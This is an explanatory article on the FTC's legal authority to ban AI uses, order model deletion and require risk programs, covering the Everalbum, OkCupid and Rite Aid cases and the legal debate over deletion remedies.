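# FTC orders that ban AI uses, delete models and require risk programs

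## What the FTC can order, and on what legal authority

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law and, alongside the Justice Department, antitrust law. Congress created it in 1914 and has never given it a general statute on artificial intelligence. Since 2019, the agency has used an old and very broad prohibition of unfair or deceptive business practices to order companies to delete trained models, bar a retailer from using facial recognition for five years, and require programs for testing and monitoring automated systems. Three orders show the range: those against Everalbum, a photo storage app, in 2021; the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023; and Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, in 2024. The Commission set aside the Rytr order the following year. Companies agreed to nearly all of the FTC's orders in this area, so judges have reviewed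 little of the authority behind them.

### Section 5 and its two tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Unfairness and deception have separate legal tests, and the FTC needs to satisfy only one.

Deception is a simpler test than unfairness. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) describes deception as a claim, omission or practice that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that matters to the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. A broken privacy promise easily meets this test, and many cases about training data began with one.

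Section 5(n) defines an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the origins of this test in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a data security case. In 1964 the Commission adopted a looser standard based on, among other things, whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous. It relied on that standard in 1978 when it tried to ban all advertising directed at children. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut it down for several days. The Commission then narrowed its test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote the injury factors from that letter into the Act.

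The Eleventh Circuit also read in a requirement that the standard of conduct the company broke be grounded in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. In its view, substantial injury alone is not enough. For harm done by an algorithm, the FTC would then have to point to something like the law of negligence, which the court supplied for it in *LabMD*.

### From investigation to order

An investigation usually begins out of public view. In consumer protection cases, FTC staff can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, give testimony or answer written questions. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" the company is breaking the law, they can bring a case within the agency or in court.

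In an administrative case, the Commission issues a complaint. A company that wants to settle, as Everalbum did, signs a consent agreement, in which it accepts a binding order without admitting liability and waives judicial review. The Commission publishes the agreement, normally for thirty days of comment, and then decides whether to make the order final. A company that contests the complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge. It can appeal the decision to the commissioners and then petition a federal court of appeals.

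The FTC can ask a federal district judge for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act. To settle such a case, the two sides agree on the text of a stipulated order, which the judge then signs. The Rite Aid order is one example.

The routes differ mainly in what happens after a breach. A company that violates a final Commission order owes civil penalties, which the government must sue for in district court. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could bring penalties of up to about $19.4 million. The $53,088 maximum was set in January 2025 and still applied in July 2026. White House budget officials told agencies to keep their 2025 levels because there was no cost-of-living adjustment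 for 2026, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026), which is probably why the maximum stayed the same.

A company that violates a stipulated injunction faces contempt of court instead. The FTC asks the judge to order the company to show cause why it should not be sanctioned, and the FTC must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The judge then chooses the sanction, since there is no fixed schedule of penalties.

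A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. *What Can You Buy for $51,744*, a note to advertisers from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that penalties become available when a company violates an FTC rule or an existing order, but not normally for an unfair or deceptive practice alone. Congress left the Commission to define "unfair" case by case, and it would be harsh to fine a company for failing to predict the definition. Congress did attach penalties to some narrower statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, which the FTC used in 2022 to obtain both a penalty and model deletion from the company formerly called Weight Watchers. But in an ordinary AI case under Section 5 alone, the terms of the order are most of what the FTC can get.

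### Three remedies and the reach of an order

A use ban bars a company from using or offering a given kind of AI system, temporarily or permanently. Algorithmic disgorgement, also called model deletion, requires a company to delete models or algorithms derived from data it wrongly obtained or used. A risk program is a documented set of assessments, tests, training, monitoring and corrections that an order requires for an automated system.

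The use ban has the strongest legal basis, because cease-and-desist orders and injunctions are meant to make companies stop doing something. But a ban on a whole technology also covers uses that would otherwise be lawful. A retailer banned from using facial recognition cannot run even an accurate system or one its customers have agreed to.

The FTC can issue orders broader than the original violation under a doctrine called "fencing-in" relief. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952) that the Commission need not confine an order to the exact form of the past violation and may "close all roads to the prohibited goal." Under *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the remedy must be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. In *Telebrands Corp. v. FTC* (2006), the Fourth Circuit considered how serious and deliberate the violation was, how easily the company could repeat it with other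 products, and whether the company had violated the law before. It upheld an order that covered the company's claims for other products as well as for the electronic abdominal belt at issue.

Most of the case law on fencing-in concerns advertising, and banning a company from using a class of software is a significant extension of orders that bar unsupported claims for any product. A time-limited ban on a company that deployed a system carelessly for years probably satisfies the *Telebrands* factors, but a permanent ban after one careless episode would be harder to defend.

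### Model deletion after AMG Capital

The FTC's authority to order model deletion is the most disputed, largely because of a case about payday loans. A district court found that Scott Tucker's lending companies had deceived borrowers. Under Section 13(b), it enjoined him from further violations and ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement, which is the surrender of gains from wrongdoing. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It reasoned that Section 13(b) authorizes an "injunction", which governs future conduct. Section 19 of the Act does allow monetary relief, but in a case like Tucker's the FTC must first complete its own administrative proceeding. The Court thought Congress was unlikely to have set such conditions if the FTC could avoid them by going straight to court. The ruling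 settled a split among the federal appeals courts that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, had opened only in 2019, when the Seventh Circuit abandoned its own precedent.

The FTC can still obtain money in some cases. Gordon, in *Ninth Circuit Affirms the FTC's Authority to Seek Damages After AMG Capital*, describes a later case in which the Ninth Circuit upheld more than $7 million in sanctions against people who ran an illegal multilevel marketing scheme. But the FTC lost its quickest way of taking profits from a first-time violator, and Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, writing for other lawyers, linked that loss to the attractiveness of model deletion.

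Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deletion orders should survive the ruling. Such an order does not require the company to pay money, and it governs future conduct by requiring the company to stop using the model. He also describes harms that can continue after a company deletes the training data, because the model retains what it learned. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT, and a model can go on making inferences about people, including people whose data it never contained. On this view, an order to delete the model prevents future injury, much as an order to take down a false advertisement does.

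A defendant would argue that model deletion is a form of disgorgement, which the Supreme Court has said Section 13(b) does not allow. FTC officials themselves called the remedy "disgorgement". The defendant would also quote Rohit Chopra, who said as a commissioner that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception," and Samuel Levine, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau and based the remedy on the principle that companies should not profit from illegal data practices. It would add that a trained model is a valuable asset built in the past, that destroying it takes away a past gain just as a payment would, and that the FTC is again using an injunction to get around Section 19.

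The remedy's name does not determine whether it is lawful, and Wilf-Townsend has the stronger argument on the text of the statute. A review of his article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes the odd consequence that "algorithmic disgorgement" may be lawful precisely because it is not disgorgement. But if deletion is an ordinary injunction, the FTC can no longer justify it by saying that wrongdoers should not keep their gains. It has to show that the model's continued use threatens consumers, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor destroying the model.

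Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion was plausibly proportionate in the FTC's cases so far, because the models were specialized tools whose value came largely from the tainted data. But the orders are worded much more broadly. Since the first one, against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019, they have typically covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. The complete works of Shakespeare, for example, come to about 1.18 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), or roughly 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If a company had unlawfully obtained that small a share of its training data, the standard wording would require it to delete the whole model. Traditional disgorgement would not support this, since it requires a causal link between the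 wrong and the gain, and a proportionate award. Wilf-Townsend would have courts ask how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would do.

*AMG Capital* concerned only Section 13(b), so it does not directly apply to orders that the Commission issues through its own proceedings, such as the one against Everalbum. For those orders, the question is whether "cease and desist" can include "destroy". *Heater v. FTC* (1974) raises some doubt, because the Ninth Circuit held that the Commission could not use a cease-and-desist order to make a company refund its customers. The FTC Act also has nothing comparable to the Copyright Act's provision that expressly allows the destruction of articles used to make infringing copies. The New York Times relied on that provision when it asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models.

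### LabMD and the drafting of risk programs

Risk programs have a different weakness, illustrated by the FTC's case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer against company policy, which exposed a file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. An administrative law judge dismissed the case for lack of substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed his decision and ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

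The Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was unfair, but it vacated the FTC's order because an order that carries heavy penalties has to be specific enough to obey. The court illustrated the problem with an imagined contempt hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD's security program lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and the FTC's expert testifies that it does. The judge cannot tell from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered x anyway, the FTC could return for y and then for z, and the court would end up managing LabMD's data security. The judges added that a narrow order, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized software, might have been easy to enforce.

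An AI risk program is open to the same attack, perhaps more so, because experts agree less about how to test a model adequately than about passwords and firewalls. An order to "take reasonable steps to prevent biased outputs" would fail as the order against LabMD did. To hold up, an order has to specify the tests, how often the company must run them, what records it must keep, and which results require it to fix the system or switch it off. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, announced more specific data security orders and cited *LabMD* as one reason. But a company can complete every listed step and still run a harmful system, and tests written for one generation of models may miss the faults of the next.

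*LabMD* binds only courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but its practical reach is wider. A company that loses before the Commission may petition the court of appeals anywhere it does business, so a national company can choose the Eleventh Circuit. A company that settles gives up the right to petition, but vagueness becomes a problem again if the FTC ever has to prove a breach of the order.

### Settlements as precedent

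When Wilf-Townsend published in 2025, no court had ruled on model deletion and nobody had challenged the FTC's authority to order it. There appears to have been no ruling in a contested FTC case since. The closest thing to a reasoned decision is the Commission's own opinion against Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt and did not defend itself.

A settlement binds only the company that signed it. Under one provision of the Act, the FTC can seek penalties from a company that was never party to an order if that company knowingly engages in a practice the Commission has already condemned. But the Commission must have reached its finding in a litigated proceeding, not through a consent order. Even then, the company can contest both the facts and the conclusion that the practice was unfair.

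Settlements still have influence because lawyers read them to learn what the FTC is likely to demand, so they serve as a guide to the current commissioners' views. The remedies have never been uniform. In 2023, the FTC charged that Amazon had unlawfully kept children's Alexa recordings and used them to train voice recognition. It restricted future training on such recordings but let Amazon keep the models it had already built. In 2026, it settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive handling of data and did not require them to delete anything. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said all options remained available but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem."

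## Everalbum: deleting models built on misused photos

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in November 2019. The company, Cambridge Analytica, had already collapsed. It had helped pay for a personality survey that the Cambridge University researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran through a Facebook app. Half of the participants at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that the partners then added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information." The app still collected each participant's Facebook user ID, which leads to a named profile.

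About 250,000 to 270,000 people in the United States authorized the app. Kogan used their survey answers and the public pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score their Facebook friends, some 50 to 65 million people, who had not taken the survey. If the FTC had ordered only the deletion of the raw data, anyone who still had the algorithm could have kept using it to score new people.

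The FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any work product derived from it, including "algorithms or equations." Kogan and Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, had already agreed to similar terms in settlements that the FTC put out for comment that July. The firm itself had been bankrupt since May 2018, so the order had little effect on it. Everalbum seems to have been the first company still in business to receive such an order. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) described the Everalbum settlement as apparently the first to require deletion of work product built on ill-gotten data, which overlooks Cambridge Analytica.

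### The photo app and the face recognition business

Everalbum launched its photo app, Ever, in 2015, and about 12 million people installed it. In February 2017 the company added a "Friends" feature, which used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Everalbum switched the feature on for all mobile users and gave them no way to switch it off.

In May 2018 Everalbum began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition, and turned it off unless they clicked "Yes." Other users did not get this choice until April 2019. Meanwhile, from July 2018, a help page on the company's website implied that face recognition ran only if a user had turned it on. This was false for most users, and the FTC made it the first of its two deception charges. About a quarter of the roughly 300,000 users who eventually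 made a choice turned face recognition off.

The second charge concerned Everalbum's promise to customers that deactivating an account would permanently delete their photos and videos. About 36,000 people deactivated their accounts after January 2017, but the company deleted none of their files until at least October 2019.

Everalbum also used the photos to develop its own face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses under the brand Paravision for uses such as security and access control. It extracted millions of faces from Ever users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets.

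| Training set | Ever users left out | What Everalbum did with the resulting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2017 | None on grounds of location or consent | Tested and discarded it |
| April 2018 | Apparent residents of the US and the EU | Tested and discarded it |
| June 2018 | Apparent residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Submitted it to a federal standards agency for accuracy testing |
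| August 2019 | Anyone who had not turned face recognition on | Used it in Ever and in Paravision's products |

These details complicate the usual summary of the case, that a company deceived its users and built a product from their photos. All four sets left out images from deactivated accounts, so Everalbum apparently did not train on the photos it wrongly kept. The set behind the commercial product contained only photos from users who had turned face recognition on. However, the pop-up message asked those users whether they wanted Ever to create albums of them and their friends, and did not mention training a product for sale to security companies. Still, the FTC did not charge Everalbum with deceiving anyone about training.

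### Photos, embeddings and models

The order required Everalbum to delete photos, face embeddings and models, and each duty covered a different group of users.

A face embedding is a list of numbers that a face recognition model computes from a picture of a face. The model is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people, so software can recognize someone by comparing a new list with a stored one. A company that deleted a user's photos but kept the embeddings could still recognize that user in a new picture.

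Everalbum, which renamed itself Paravision in September 2021, reproduced the order's terms in a compliance report. Within thirty days, it had to delete the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to deactivate an Ever account by the date of the order. Within ninety days, it had to delete the embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to their creation. It also had ninety days to delete the models, whether or not users had consented. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) quotes the definition, which covers any model or algorithm "developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from users of the Ever mobile app. The company could therefore keep active users' photos and consenting users' embeddings, but it had to delete any model trained on either.

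The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that a law or court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

The Commission voted 4–0 in May 2021 to finalize the order, according to the FTC (2021). By then the company had closed the Ever app, and a Paravision representative had said in January that its current model used no data from Ever. The compliance report, filed a year after the order, describes technology trained on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought abroad from suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent. It also describes that technology as among the highest ranked in the world. Paravision had evidently replaced whatever it deleted, and the order did not take away its customers or its engineers' experience.

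Outsiders know little about the deletion itself. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked for public reporting. The report's only sentence on the three duties confirms that the company submitted its sworn statements on time.

### The fruits of deception

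*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2021) made the fullest argument for the remedy at the time, calling the order "an important course correction." In 2019 the Commission had voted 3–2 to let Google and YouTube keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained data on children. It had also voted 3–2 to let Facebook keep its face recognition technology after a case about unlawful face recognition practices. Chopra thought that companies that built technology with misused data should lose both the technology and the data, particularly since the FTC could not fine Everalbum for a first offense. He also noted that Everalbum had taken more care with users in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had their own biometric laws, and he urged Congress not to override such laws.

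Rebecca Slaughter, then the acting chair, compared the remedy to the refunds the FTC obtains when a company sells a product deceptively. In a speech that Singer and Goodyear quote, she said violators should give up "not only the ill-gotten data, but also the benefits."

The principle is appealing, but it fits the facts of Everalbum loosely. The alleged misstatement about face recognition ran from July 2018 to April 2019, and Everalbum compiled none of its four training sets in those months. The broken promise to delete photos concerned accounts that the company left out of training. To prove that the charged deceptions produced the models, the FTC would have had to argue, less directly, that people uploaded photos to Ever because they believed they could control and delete them. Chopra suggested something like this when he wrote that Everalbum had baited consumers into using a free app. That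 may well be true, but Everalbum settled, so the FTC never had to prove it.

### Later orders and the OkCupid settlement

Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell names five more companies whose FTC orders required model deletion: Weight Watchers in 2022, the security camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023, and Rite Aid and the antivirus company Avast in 2024 (though the FTC announced the Rite Aid order in 2023). Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum bring the total to seven, not counting the separate settlements with Kogan and Nix. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Algorithm disgorgement*, Ring had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed.

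The count had probably not risen by March 2026, when the FTC announced its settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* describes the settlement as the agency's first Section 5 privacy case since Andrew Ferguson became chairman.

The facts resemble Everalbum's and are arguably worse. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, wrote to one of OkCupid's founders that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data." OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, without a formal agreement or any limits on their use. It did not tell its users, and its privacy policy ruled out such sharing. Clarifai trained face recognition models on the photos.

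The settlement permanently prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* lists the other terms: sworn acknowledgments, a compliance report after one year, ten years of record-keeping, and a twenty-year term overall. It lists no duty to delete photos or models. Clarifai was not a party to the case, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. The FTC could still have tried to get Clarifai's models deleted through an order to OkCupid, because it had required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete models trained on the chain's data.

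The FTC's order did not require deletion, but on April 7, 2026 Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data. The FTC may have secured the deletion informally, but a certification outside an order does not carry the civil penalties or contempt sanctions that follow when a company breaches one. Clarifai had held the photos for about twelve years and did not say how long it had used the models. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" and criticized the FTC for settling for less.

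On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures," according to Law360. One settlement does not establish a policy, but a company negotiating with the current Commission would cite this one.

### Why the FTC orders whole models deleted

Deleting an entire model looks crude when only some of its training data was misused, and an obvious alternative is to make the company remove that data's influence from the model. Doing so, which researchers call machine unlearning, is much harder than deleting a row from a database.

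During training, software slightly adjusts a model's numerical weights to reduce its errors on a small batch of examples, then repeats the process with the next batch, starting from the adjusted weights. After many thousands of rounds, every weight reflects a mixture of many examples, and no separate part of the model holds the contribution of one user's photos. To subtract that contribution exactly, an engineer would have to know how all the later adjustments would have gone without it. The dependable way to find out is to retrain the model from the beginning without the photos. A small company can probably afford this for a face recognition model, but retraining a leading language model costs far more.

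Some methods take less computing than retraining the whole model, but they have drawbacks. A developer can divide the training data into groups, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model that used the deleted data. But the developer has to plan for this before training starts, and the combined system may be less accurate. Alternatively, the developer can train a finished model a little further so that it performs badly on the data that must be removed. This often hides the information without removing it, and further training or a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes bring it back.

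It is also difficult to verify that a model no longer reflects the deleted photos. A regulator can test whether the model is more confident about photos whose influence was supposedly removed than about photos it has never processed. If the test finds nothing, the influence may be gone or the test may be too weak to detect it. Examining the model's weights does not settle the question either, because different training sets can produce very similar models. For strong proof, a regulator would need reliable records of the whole training process or would have to watch the company retrain the model.

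Lathrop GPM's *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law firm's guide, says that removing such data is often extremely difficult or impossible, so the remedy can mean destroying the entire model. Complete deletion is easier to define, but a regulator still has to trust the company when it says no copies remain. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the Facebook data they held. Kogan and an affiliate certified that they had done so, but the FTC found in 2019 that other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it. A company could also train a new model on the old one's outputs before deleting the old one. The words "in whole or in part" would probably cover the new model, but the FTC might never learn that it existed.

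### Is deletion the right remedy?

The legal scholar Christina Lee argues that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies. Kaminski's review sets out the argument of her article, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which was still forthcoming when Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed it in *Scaling Laws* in August. In cases like Everalbum, the FTC orders deletion because the company obtained or used the training data wrongfully. In Rite Aid, the FTC also objected to what the retailer did with its face recognition system. Lee compares this second kind of deletion to a product recall, which protects the public from a dangerous product whether or not the manufacturer behaved badly.

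To have a model deleted because of misused data, a regulator should have to show where the data came from, even if the model is accurate and harmless to use. Recalling a model as unsafe should instead require evidence of a recurring hazardous defect, and lawfully obtained data is no defense. A recall can begin with warning labels or minor repairs and escalate to stopping sales and requiring refunds. The EU's AI Act already provides a legal model for this approach, since it lets authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system.

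Lee objects to deletion mainly because it often falls on the wrong companies. One company may collect the data for an AI product, another train a large general-purpose model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the result. Deletion may barely affect the wrongdoer while seriously damaging businesses that built on the model in good faith. It may also fail to repair the harm. A shopper misidentified by a face recognition system is no better off if the retailer replaces it with an equally inaccurate system trained on properly licensed photos.

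The OkCupid case shows how a deletion order can penalize the wrong company. OkCupid broke its privacy promise but did not own the models, so deleting them would have done it almost no direct harm. The loss would have fallen on Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything. But Clarifai was not blameless, since its founder had asked for the data. Lee accepts that deletion can be justified when the offense is egregious or the potential harm is great, but she expects most cases to meet neither condition.

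Defenders of deletion argue first from incentives. The World Privacy Forum, in *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, agrees with Chopra and Slaughter that a company should not keep the gains of its misconduct. Tiffany Li, a law professor, calls the imprint that data leaves in a trained model an "algorithmic shadow." In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) explored uses of the remedy outside consumer protection law. Deletion also spares regulators the notoriously difficult task of pricing a privacy violation.

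These arguments answer the objection that the wrongdoer loses little, but only if the wrongdoer owns a valuable model and cannot easily replace it. Paravision apparently could replace its model easily. The arguments also do not help innocent customers of a model's developer.

Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues in *Ordering Model Deletion* that deletion would probably be excessive and unlawful in some cases, such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. He proposes that courts consider, among other factors, how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. Kaminski replies that this would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion avoids. Everalbum supports her objection, because the company mixed millions of faces from Ever with images from public datasets. Measuring the value of the Ever photos would have required training a second model without them and comparing the two.

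That expense would be reasonable before destroying a model that thousands of other businesses depend on, but excessive for a small company's face recognition software. Wilf-Townsend's narrower remedies include fine-tuning, unlearning and filters that block certain outputs. Each would avoid deleting the model, but the FTC would have to keep checking that the remedy worked. A filter, for instance, leaves the weights unchanged, and users may find ways around it.

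## Rite Aid: a five-year ban and a required risk program

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought its facial recognition software from two vendors, whereas Everalbum had misused photos to build its own. From about 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used the software in hundreds of stores, mostly in and around large cities, to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In a complaint filed in federal court in December 2023, the FTC (2023) charged that this use was unfair because the company had not taken reasonable steps to protect shoppers from harm caused by false matches. It also charged Rite Aid with violating a 2010 FTC order on data security.

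Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court tested them. The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* quotes a company statement that disputed the allegations and called the system a "pilot program" in a "limited" number of stores. "Pilot" is an odd description because the system was used for eight years, and the complaint describes a separate pilot before a wider rollout. "Limited" is fairer, since the complaint says that just over 130 stores made up a majority of those using the system, which implies a total below 300. The chain had 2,284 stores when it went bankrupt in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*.

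### From enrollment to confrontation

Each enrollment in Rite Aid's watchlist consisted of a person's picture and, where known, their name, year of birth and alleged misconduct. Employees took the pictures from security cameras or with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license. The complaint alleges that Rite Aid urged store security staff to add as many people as they could. The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people or more, and the company generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

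Cameras captured the faces of people entering or moving through a store, and the software compared each face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their work phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, but usually not the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed. For most watchlist entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify," which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

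A large watchlist makes false positives hard to avoid, and every needless enrollment adds to the risk. If a watchlist holds 20,000 pictures and the software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in ten million, each shopper has about a 0.2% chance of setting off a false alert. A store with 1,000 visitors a day can then expect two false alerts a day. Few of those visitors are likely to be on the watchlist, so false alerts can outnumber correct ones.

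According to the complaint, employees who trusted false alerts followed shoppers, searched them, accused them in front of family or coworkers, and ordered them to leave before they could buy medicine. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset.

### The five alleged failures

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never properly assessed the risks to shoppers. An internal presentation that recommended expanding the program listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance." The FTC also alleged that the company did not consider who would be harmed by the system's mistakes. About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in plurality-White areas, where White people were the largest racial or ethnic group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in plurality non-White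 areas. By these figures, a store in a plurality non-White area was about six times as likely to have the system as a store in a plurality-White area.

The evidence that the software itself made more mistakes about some groups is less direct. The FTC found that alerts in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in plurality-White areas. The same was true of alerts for enrollments with typically feminine names compared with masculine ones. Low-scoring alerts were more often false, so it is reasonable to infer that the software made more mistakes about these groups, but Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to measure error rates. In one incident, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair." The employees called the police and asked her to leave before realizing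 the mistake.

The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid failed to test the software before using it. Its first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, yet Rite Aid did not ask for test results or measure false positives during its pilot. It failed to do so again when it changed vendors.

The third alleged failure concerned image quality. Rite Aid's policy called for even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but employees regularly enrolled pictures that were blurry, dark or taken from an angle. One employee told a vendor that most of the images were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst. An executive reported that one picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day an employee added it. The enrollment for that picture included an instruction for staff to contact the police.

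Rite Aid also trained its employees poorly. Its policy called for one to two hours of training, but it almost never checked whether employees had received it. The materials explained how to use the software but included little or nothing about false positives, and Rite Aid never taught employees how to compare two faces. When an alert's instructions were only to observe a shopper or provide customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing.

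Finally, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not monitor the system's accuracy. The first vendor's software had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second vendor's did, and company policy required employees to "resolve" each alert by recording what happened. Between December 2019 and July 2020, they left about two thirds of alerts unresolved. During the same months, the system generated over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Distance alone does not prove an error, because the person could have traveled. But more than 2,000 alerts occurred so soon before or after a distant alert for the same enrollment that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

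### The Bronx enrollment

On May 16, 2020, employees at a store in the Bronx added a picture to the watchlist. By July it had generated over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 percent of the chain's alerts in that period. More than 99 percent of the picture's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. On at least four occasions, it set off alerts in both New York and California within 24 hours. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of the picture's alerts, and they marked all of those as bad matches.

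Rite Aid could have caught this with a simple rule that removed a picture after two confirmed false matches. Although employees recorded few outcomes, they had probably labeled a couple of dozen alerts as bad. If they did so at a steady rate, the second bad label would have come within roughly the first hundred alerts.

The FTC later included a version of this rule in its order, but required the company to check the watchlist only once a month. On that schedule, the Bronx picture could have produced several hundred alerts before anyone removed it. An automatic distance check would have worked faster. The software could suspend an enrollment until an employee reviews it if most of its first ten alerts come from stores hundreds of miles away. This might briefly suspend the picture of a shoplifter who had crossed the country, but it would not depend on busy store employees recording outcomes.

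### The ban and the deletion deadlines

A federal judge in Pennsylvania approved the settlement on February 26, 2024. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the Commission replaced its 2010 order on March 5 with a new one containing the detailed terms. Because these terms are in a Commission order, a breach could have brought civil penalties.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rite Aid for five years, until about March 2029, from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores, pharmacies and online shops. Rite Aid could not avoid the ban by having a contractor run the system. The ban did not cover ordinary security cameras. It also allowed systems that identified employees or helped provide medical care, as long as the people concerned had expressly consented.

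Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used or collected for facial recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Within 60 days, it had to identify the outside companies that had received any of this material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. This duty did not extend to government agencies, so the police could keep any pictures Rite Aid had given them.

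### The risk program

The order required Rite Aid to create a risk program only if it used biometric surveillance in the future. During the five-year ban on facial recognition, the program could apply only to other biometric tools, such as voice recognition. Afterward, it would have applied to facial recognition too, until the order expired after twenty years.

| What the FTC alleged | What the order required |
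|---|---|
| Rite Aid ignored the risks to shoppers | A written risk assessment before use and every year |
| It did not test the software before using it | Realistic tests before use and every year |
| It enrolled poor pictures | Written quality standards and a monthly review of the watchlist |
| It barely trained employees | Annual training on judging matches, image quality and human bias |
| It did not track false positives | A record of whether each alert was accurate and how employees responded |
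| It hid the system from shoppers | Public notices and individual written notices |
| It kept pictures indefinitely | A deletion schedule, normally with a five-year limit |

Rite Aid would first have had to put the program in writing and assign a qualified employee to run it. The risk assessment would have had to examine what could happen to a misidentified shopper, what data the developer had used to train the software, and which communities lived near the chosen stores. It also would have had to consider whether people could avoid the system without losing access to the store, which matters when the store fills their prescriptions.

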